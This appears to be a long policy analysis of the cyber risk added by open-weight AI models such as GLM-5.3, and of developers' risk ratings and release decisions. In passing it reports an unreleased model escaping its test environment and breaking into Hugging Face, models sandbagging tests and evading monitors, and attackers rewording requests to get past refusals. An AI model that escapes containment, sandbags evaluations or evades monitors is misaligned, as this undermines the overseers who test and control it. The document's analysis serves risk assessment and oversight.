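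Later models also suggest that blocking these answers causes only a limited delay. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. If open developers can improve this much without building a new base model, which is the slow and expensive part, they can respond to a closed release within months.

Computing power could matter more. Mowshowitz attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size, and training a model that large takes many advanced chips. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If he is right, stricter enforcement of those controls might lengthen the lag.

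Governments and developers of closed models can also restrict who uses the best models. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, and in December Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, as Martin reports. Such limits leave rivals with fewer of the models' answers to copy. They also shut out some defenders, who then benefit less from any extra time the limits create.

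The developers of open models have the most direct control over the lag. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which was short compared with a lag of several months. Withholding the weights entirely could have a much larger effect, because the lag depends on the best open model. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, attackers might have had to wait until Kimi K3.1 Pro in November for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, and defenders would have had about seven months instead of five.

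## Marginal risk: what an open release adds

The marginal risk of Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with search engines, free security tools, older open-weight models, and whatever they could get out of closed ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models raise the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology. Many of the paper's 25 authors are academics, but some worked for companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

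We can write the definition as a subtraction:

marginal risk = H(B + M) − H(B)

The marginal risk of an open release is H(B + M) − H(B), where B is the baseline of everything attackers could use anyway, M is the new model, and H is the harm expected over a period such as a year, after defenders have done what they can. The result can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can measure H directly for hacking, so people mostly argue about its components and about what belongs in B.

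### The framework applied to GLM-5.3

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps based on threat modelling, the method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

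An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because writing malicious software and searching for flaws need separate analyses. For GLM-5.3, the best-documented threat is a criminal who turns newly published fixes into exploits before users receive the update, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox for about $1,000 a version. We know much less about who could do this. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, but one person can download a model many times, and we can't tell from the count why anyone downloaded it.

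Measuring the risk an open release adds requires knowing how much risk there would be without open models. Attackers have long had software that looks for flaws automatically, and they need to find only one, while defenders have to deal with all of them. De Gregorio adds that by early 2025 criminal forums were already offering a specialised hacking model that runs on private servers. Nobody can tell whether attacks exploiting unreleased repairs have become more common, because there is no figure for how often criminals carried them out before August 2026.

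The analyst then looks at existing defences. Organisations usually layer them so that a flaw in one layer does not expose everything behind it, and many software makers pay outsiders who report flaws. Firefox's protections blocked at least one of GLM-5.3's initial exploits, and the attacks on Chrome failed. But both browsers have excellent security teams, and similar evidence is missing for hospital equipment or a small firm's accounting software.

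The analyst then asks what the open model adds. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. There is strong evidence of GLM-5.3's ability, but little that compares it with the alternatives on the same real target. An evaluator could test this by having GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, and a closed model with its safeguards in place attack the same six Firefox versions. Epoch has already built the offline set-up, so the three comparisons would cost around $18,000 in total if each model cost about as much to run as GLM-5.3.

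The analyst also has to consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Kapoor and colleagues think defenders have a lasting advantage because they can monitor their own systems for signs of an attack and analyse what they see at machine speed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). We lack a measure of how quickly fixes for the flaws it finds reach the people who need them.

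Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the result. The low estimate from 2024 was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best flaw-finding tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The assumption about access now holds for only some defenders. A large software company may have access to a restricted closed model that is stronger than GLM-5.3, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program probably has nothing better than what criminals can download. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open models will affect the balance between attack and defence.

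### Three baselines and three answers

How much GLM-5.3 appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, shows this well because it counts only finished exploits. It has 869 tasks, and Z.ai published these results with a six-hour limit per task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the result of 247 to Mythos 5, though Z.ai's page lists it under Fable 5.

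| Model | Weights | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 293 |

If the baseline is a search engine and ordinary security tools, GLM-5.3 adds nearly all of the 130 exploits for a person who lacks the expertise to write them, because those tools do not write exploits. For an expert who could have written them by hand, it mostly saves time. The release therefore looks dangerous, at least in the hands of beginners, but this comparison overstates what Z.ai's decision changed because it includes the effect of every earlier language model.

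Kimi K3's weights had been public for about a month when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 solved 130 exploit-writing tasks, including at least 60 that Kimi K3 could not. The second number could be higher, because the two models may have solved different tasks. On CyberGym, which only requires a model to reproduce a known flaw, GLM-5.3 beat the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.2 points. Axios had reported in June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Compared with models that were already public, then, GLM-5.3 added a lot to exploit writing and rather little to finding flaws.

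When the baseline is closed models, how much GLM-5.3 adds depends on their safeguards. If the safeguards stopped all exploit work, GLM-5.3 would add all 130 of its tasks. If they stopped none, it would probably add very little, because both closed models are better. If a share *p* of the work gets past the safeguards, an attacker gets roughly 247*p* tasks from Mythos 5 and 293*p* from GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards would therefore have to fail about 53% and 44% of the time, respectively, before these models were as useful to attackers as GLM-5.3.

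The evidence on *p* is mixed. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques which usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked against safeguarded Claude models, so for those techniques *p* is close to zero. But the hacker who broke into 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got past every objection by rewording his requests, so for him *p* was close to one. Both models are older, and newer safeguards may well be better. The general public cannot use Mythos 5.

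Z.ai was choosing whether to publish GLM-5.3 or keep it on its own service, not choosing between GLM-5.3 and Claude. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed option is safer without checking its defences. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider they used, including Z.ai. Keeping the weights private would have let Z.ai build better monitoring, but the monitoring it had would not have stopped the Firefox attacks.

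The added risk also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November 2026. If Moonshot would have published them anyway, GLM-5.3 mainly gave attackers comparable skills about ten weeks sooner. Similarly, Lambert thinks an imagined April leak of Mythos Preview would have made risk arrive sooner more than it would have sharply increased it. Ten weeks of earlier access could still be harmful if defenders were in the middle of repairs.

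### Ten releases that each add a little

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that similar models are already available. OpenAI used this reasoning about the biological risk of gpt-oss. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but it can also justify a series of releases that together add substantial risk.

If everyone accepted any release that raised yearly cybercrime losses by no more than 5% above the level existing models already allow, ten developers could each release a model, one after another, that raised losses by 4%, and every release would pass. Together, the ten models would raise losses by 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). If the tenth model had come out first and raised losses by 48% on its own, it would have failed the test by a wide margin.

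This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The total is the sum of the ten increases, but no developer has to justify more than one.

The tenth developer can correctly reply that holding back would prevent only its own 4%. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's decision changes, but it is a poor way to judge the rule that all ten developers follow, because following that rule produced the 48%.

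Small steps also give defenders time to adjust, which a single large release would not. If defenders undo three-quarters of each increase before the next model arrives, the total increase is about 10% instead of 48%. This advantage depends on defenders keeping up, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Some of the actual steps in 2026 were larger. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench more than doubled between June and August. But Kimi K3.1 Pro resembles the thought experiment. On Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, it scored slightly below an open model from DeepSeek, and so added nothing by that comparison, but it scored 48 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3, published about three months earlier.

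One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date such as January 2026 and measure every later model against it. Used alone, a fixed baseline would eventually rule out releasing models weaker than those anyone can already download, which would prevent no harm. It makes more sense to report both the increase in risk from the latest release and the total increase since the fixed date.

### Why open release may be riskier

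The general argument against open release is that a developer who publishes any model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, fix released copies or recall them, and that the model is often cheap to run. Each of these claims is broadly right, but the objections to them are stronger than critics of open models tend to admit.

Developers cannot monitor private use of their open models. But many people use these models through hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with those companies to watch for misuse, though an attacker can avoid them by running the model privately.

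A stronger objection is that monitoring closed models may not catch much misuse either. Uren argues that no one can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about the user. But a closed provider can at least check who its customers are.

A provider can also ban an attacker, but this often only delays them, since they may return under another name or switch providers. With an open model there is no account to close, although a model as large as GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, still needs powerful servers. Companies that rent out servers can turn customers away if they know what those customers are doing. eWeek reports that Z.ai planned to restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. That restriction can work on Z.ai's own service, but it probably wouldn't stop someone who has the weights from using those features.

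The clearest advantage of closed models is probably that their developers can fix them after release. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can patch their models, whereas an open developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, which attackers have no reason to do. Still, a patch helps only after someone has found the weakness, and a model with hundreds of known jailbreaks very likely has others that nobody has reported.

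The ability to recall a closed model is a limited safeguard, because developers can lose control of closed models too. In 2023, Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but copies soon circulated publicly. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Recall offered no protection in that case because the model had not been released. These cases show that keeping weights private does not guarantee control, though publishing them is still hard to reverse.

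Low running costs let an attacker make more attempts, but openness is only part of the reason costs are low. A closed provider could charge just as little, and a criminal using a stolen account pays nothing. Defenders benefit from low prices too. But once a model is openly released, no company can raise the price or limit how much a customer uses.

Most of these objections are about how badly closed developers use their control at present. A provider whose monitoring fails this month can improve it next month, but Z.ai cannot do that for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. If we count only misuse and leave out the benefits, publishing a model is at least as risky as offering the same model as a closed service. How much riskier depends on what the closed provider would have done with its control.

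### The case for openness

Private hosting keeps confidential data in-house, which is especially useful in security work. The records of a break-in may contain passwords and customer data, which the victim would not want to send to another company during an attack. Private hosting also protects users from losing access, because a government can't cut off a model already running on their own servers by giving orders to its developer. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, foreign defenders who relied on it had to find an alternative.

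Z.ai's strongest evidence for defensive use is a public register of 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 helped to find across 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they include flaws in operating systems and browser engines, some about 40 years old. Finding flaws that old in software that experts have reviewed for decades is impressive, and each repair protects everyone who installs it.

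Outsiders can check only a little of this so far. An article by the Italian company noze, *GLM-5.3*, reports that as of 18 August Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws, about 2%, and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, which is normal practice while maintainers prepare repairs. SC Media describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity, but noze describes the same number as high or critical.

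The register is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that publishing its weights was useful, because Z.ai had not yet published them on 18 August. Chosen partners had found the flaws. The security company Clouditera submitted 56% of them, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in a similar way with a closed model. Publishing the weights extends this work to defenders who would not have been chosen as partners, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3's low cost to be a boon for defence.

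Experts disagree about how large such benefits are. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another expert in the same article, calls this overstated. Delangue is right that defenders can reuse a defence with almost no extra effort, but attackers can reuse a working exploit just as easily until their victims install the patch.

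Open weights also help researchers, including safety researchers. They can examine a model's internals, which closed services normally hide, and AISI says some of its work on model transparency depends on this. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments on them. Safety filters can also hinder research, such as a psychologist's attempt to simulate how people insult each other online.

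Perhaps the deepest argument for open models is that if the best models are all closed, a handful of companies decide what everyone else may do with them, including which defenders get the strongest tools. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing the mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Her view carries some weight because she has also studied the risks, and her 2023 study of them was one of the seven that Kapoor and colleagues examined.

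Relying on a few models is also risky. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which put huge numbers of computers at risk because they used the same kinds of processor. Because users can adapt open models in different ways, these models may be less likely to fail all at once. But they do little to reduce concentration among AI chip makers, and an attacker can exploit a flaw shared by every copy of a popular open model.

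Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six-step framework cannot be used to weigh these benefits against marginal risk, or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model. A developer could therefore have good reasons to publish a model despite considerable marginal risk, and lack them even when the risk is small.

### Who holds which position

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was the best-known defender of open weights in 2026 and used his first post on X to support them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*). That month, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

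Nvidia has a clear financial interest in open models. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that if a few large customers dominated AI, they could design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. Thousands of companies running open models would give Nvidia many more buyers. Writing after Huang resigned in November, Lambert expects much of Nvidia's funding for open models to disappear.

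Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favours more caution. Warnings about open models suit both Anthropic's business, which sells access to closed models, and its policy of restricting the strongest ones. But Anthropic, like Nvidia, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Hsiao mentions a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying for tighter controls, which is compatible with opposing a ban.

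OpenAI's interests are harder to judge because it has published the open model gpt-oss and also sells closed models. After its own model broke into Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, urged organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers did. OpenAI would naturally like them to use its products. By releasing models openly, Z.ai attracts users who might never have tried a Chinese company's paid service.

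Other businesses mostly want cheap models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked US lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs. Uren, who writes about security policy, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

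All these interests are reasons to check the companies' claims. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat Anthropic's count of GLM-5.3's exploits, but it is too early to check a forecast that open models will favour defenders in the long run.

### What has changed since the NTIA's 2024 report

In 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It judged that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for growing risks and be ready to act. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the NTIA based its judgement on marginal risk.

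The NTIA's conclusion was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when no open model could build a browser exploit by itself, but it has little bearing on GLM-5.3. The NTIA expected the conclusion to need revising as models improved, so people misuse it when they cite it today as a finding that open models are safe.

The best-known open models in early 2024 included Meta's Llama 2, so American rules could have had a large effect. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, and argues that the US should make safer open models of its own a national priority. American restrictions on publishing weights would do little to hinder attackers who can download GLM-5.3, so the "already available" defence applies again, this time in favour of American developers.

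Concern in Congress has shifted accordingly. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks later had to remove at great expense. It finds that businesses across the US economy already use the models, often in ways that are hard to track. Much of its concern is dependence on China, which is separate from whether criminals gain new abilities. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

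Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by October, the US government had not banned these models or put their developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. It was relying more on restricting what public bodies may buy and supporting American competitors. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious candidate, because the largest models are useless without them.

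The government has also followed the NTIA's advice to collect evidence, though unevenly. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models. But in August the White House showed AI companies a framework under which developers voluntarily submit new models for testing before release, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it leaves out open-weight models made in the US. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although open ones may face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

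The exemption may simply reflect how far American open models had fallen behind. But if one catches up, a review after its weights are public would come too late.

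## Risk ratings and the decision to release

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether its scores are high enough to matter. Many large developers do this with a risk rating, a category such as "High" that commits them to certain precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI released a closed model that it had given its highest rating for hacking ability. Three months earlier, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.2, a much weaker model, without publishing any hacking test results. Comparing these decisions requires knowing what a rating measures and what a developer can do about a high one.

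### From a score to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company rates its models. OpenAI first describes a threat scenario, meaning who might use a model to cause severe harm and how. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It then sets a threshold, which describes the capabilities a model would need to make that harm meaningfully more likely.

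A model is rated "High" for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. To be rated "Critical", a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

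OpenAI cannot directly test whether a model would remove criminals' bottlenecks, so it uses automated tests as stand-ins. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as expert reviews, and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

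GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. OpenAI had reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested these skills with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, 15 simulated network attacks, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

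GPT-5.3-Codex reached the preset score on all three tests. On the simulated networks, it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences and clutter of real ones. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High precautions.

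Irregular, which also tested the model, describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage scenarios. A High rating reached this way means the model might have the ability, even if no one has shown that it does.

When ratings depend on preset scores, a small difference can also change the rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the newer model succeeded about three more times in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. If CVE-Bench had held the older model back, chance may have helped decide the new rating. The much larger gain on the simulated networks makes the change in rating easier to defend.

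### Where developers set their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the leading American developers, has compared their thresholds for hacking. The table paraphrases some of these thresholds.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks |
| OpenAI | Critical | Attack many well-protected systems in new ways with little or no human help |
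| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a corporate network with best-practice protection, from start to finish |

Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to measuring risk because it refers to expected harm, but that also makes it the hardest to test. An evaluator would need to estimate how many people would use the model for attacks and how much damage they would do. Meta's threshold is much easier to test, since an evaluator can build such a network and see whether the model breaks in.

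The wording listed for Anthropic may come from an older version of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally tied each level of ability to required safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July and includes regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review.

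In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that uses yellow and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory tested the leading models of the time and found that none crossed the yellow line for hacking, but open models have improved a great deal since then. A controlled release is hard to reconcile with publishing weights, so a developer of open models that followed this framework would probably have to withhold the weights of any model that crossed a yellow line.

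These thresholds all leave a lot to interpretation. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed its attack in three of ten attempts on Doing Life, AISI's simulated network with antivirus software and baseline protections. If that network counts as "reasonably hardened", there is a good case for rating the model High under OpenAI's definition. The case is weaker under Meta's threshold, which lists full patching and multi-factor login as examples of best practice. Kimi failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, the only one of the three networks without a planted route. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what counts as best practice in security, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

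### Ability and remaining risk

A High or Critical rating describes what a model can do. OpenAI separately judges how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place, and can release a highly capable model if it considers that risk low enough.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the software flaws used in that benchmark during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

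OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, trained the model to refuse more reliably, and monitored its use. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). On its own service, OpenAI could restrict or close an account that made repeated suspicious requests. If the attacker had Astra's weights, nobody would be monitoring the attempts, and the attacker could also train the model to stop refusing.

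Suppose attackers attempt 1,000 projects with a model that can complete 30% of them. If a hosted service blocks 95% of the projects, about 15 succeed. If the same model can be downloaded and its safeguards block none, about 300 succeed. The model's ability rating should be the same in both cases because its ability is the same, but the remaining risk is 20 times as high when the model can be downloaded. These numbers are illustrative, and a hosted service with poor monitoring would reduce the risk much less.

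OpenAI's framework gives three examples of how safeguards can stop a malicious user. The model can resist attempts to get past its refusals, monitoring can catch misuse before it does unacceptable harm, and the developer can give access only to people it trusts. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer control access or monitor use, and users can remove the model's refusals. The developer therefore has to argue that the model lacks dangerous ability, or that it adds little to what attackers already have.

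These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to publish the weights of a High model. But if another company releases a model with High or Critical ability and weaker safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other company. GLM-5.3 might be such a model. This exception has the same weakness as other arguments from marginal risk, because one company's release can become the next company's reason to relax its own requirements.

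The remaining risk of a hosted model is also only an estimate, and in Astra's case the final judgement was made by OpenAI, which stood to profit from the release. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that a Critical rating was possible. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, though overall it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

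The 2025 framework also calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not define which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI paused some work on Astra while it strengthened security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework in August. Outsiders therefore had no settled standard for checking the decision, although OpenAI's September announcement still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

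### Does GLM-5.2 deserve the same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex?

AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on its short hacking tasks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but this result alone may not justify treating GLM-5.2 the same way.

The conclusion does not follow, because GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating did not come from its performance on short tasks. Of OpenAI's three tests, the capture-the-flag challenges are the most like AISI's tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on them than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. A model could therefore match GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks and still be below the High threshold.

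GPT-5.3-Codex stood out on the simulated networks, and GLM-5.2's known results on similar work are weaker. AISI compares GLM-5.2's progress on simulated networks with that of Opus 4.5, an older model, but not with that of GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but could not finish it. It placed the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI did not rate High, but judged it less reliable than either. Reliability matters here because consistency is one of the three skills OpenAI looks for.

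On the other hand, GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and neither did GPT-5.3-Codex. That result cannot justify giving them different ratings.

The most direct missing evidence is GLM-5.2's performance on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI developed the 15 network scenarios internally, so it would probably have to run that test itself or share the scenarios. CVE-Bench is public, and an outside group could run it on GLM-5.2 with the settings OpenAI describes. If the model scored near 90% over 102 attempts, the margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction, so a borderline score would be largely inconclusive.

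A more important gap is that all these results describe GLM-5.2 largely as Z.ai released it. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to have the same access an attacker will have, such as the ability to fine-tune a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. CAISI did not test an altered version, and AISI made no special effort to maximize the model's performance. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model, shows how much capability further training could add. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training, but OpenAI assumed a skilled and well-funded attacker in its study of gpt-oss.

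As released, GLM-5.2 would probably have missed at least one of OpenAI's three preset scores and stayed below the High rating, but with heavy retraining it might well have reached all three. A developer following OpenAI's precautionary approach would then have had to treat the model as High before publishing its weights.

The two models would pose different risks even with the same rating. OpenAI monitors conversations with GPT-5.3-Codex, can send risky requests to a weaker model, and asks people who often use its more dangerous functions to verify their identity. Z.ai can do none of this when someone runs GLM-5.2 privately.

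### What a rating leaves out

An ability rating does not estimate how likely harm is, which also depends on how many attackers use the model, what they want, and how well their targets are defended. A model rated High that has few malicious users could do less harm than a weaker one that thousands of criminals use every day. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers usually set thresholds for ability because risk thresholds, though more direct, would require estimates that are hard to make reliably.

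A model rated below High can still be dangerous. OpenAI's threat scenarios for hacking concern long, coordinated campaigns, and the company treats phishing, simple malicious software and opportunistic ransomware as a separate problem. Suppose a model helped criminals carry out 10,000 break-ins that cost their victims $1 million each. The total damage would be $10 billion, well short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could correctly rate that model below High even though releasing it would do serious harm to small firms and hospitals.

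The definition of severe harm can change with the purpose of the document. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the framework describes its upper two tiers of hacking ability in nearly the same way as High and Critical, so the threshold for ability is no lower even though the figures for harm are.

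Ratings also go out of date. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model. It plans to reassess its models as techniques improve. Raising an open-weight model's rating after release, however, would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

A model might also do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In later tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. Fine-tuning a model on the skill being tested can help reveal its real ability, because the training rewards it for doing well. This is another reason to test a fine-tuned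 version before publishing weights.

### What developers have published to support their decisions

OpenAI published by far the most evidence for an open release. Wallace and colleagues found that an altered gpt-oss still scored below o3, which gave outsiders an argument they could examine. However, OpenAI did not say what score would have led it to keep the weights private.

According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai did promote the model's programming ability, which it placed between those of two leading Anthropic models. Programming and hacking skills are closely related, so that claim should have been a reason to test hacking ability as well.

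Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It published the model's hacking scores and initially gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this as a temporary measure, unlike the lasting restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable models. Two weeks of partner testing could reveal problems and give the partners time to repair some flaws. But the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, includes hacking scores and no safeguard results, so it does not show what the delay achieved. It also gives no threshold that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

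Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise security tasks. Both accounts could be true, since the training may have worked better than Z.ai predicted. Still, a company that trains a model for a dangerous skill has good reason to decide beforehand what it will do if the training succeeds.

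Moonshot gave a clearer reason for its choices with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It wanted to avoid extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability through open weights, and it supported this by comparing the released model with a build trained without the data removal. If the absolute frontier includes closed models, this standard would hardly ever prevent an open-weight release, because open models usually trail closed ones.

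If Moonshot meant the frontier of open models, the standard is much stricter, and the evidence is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below a DeepSeek model on Moonshot's exploit-writing test. But AISI found that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, and no other open-weight model has a published result that good on those networks. Moonshot may therefore have advanced the open frontier in carrying out whole attacks but not in writing exploits. A developer that uses a relative standard needs to name both the skill and the models it is comparing.

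### What governments can do before and after publication

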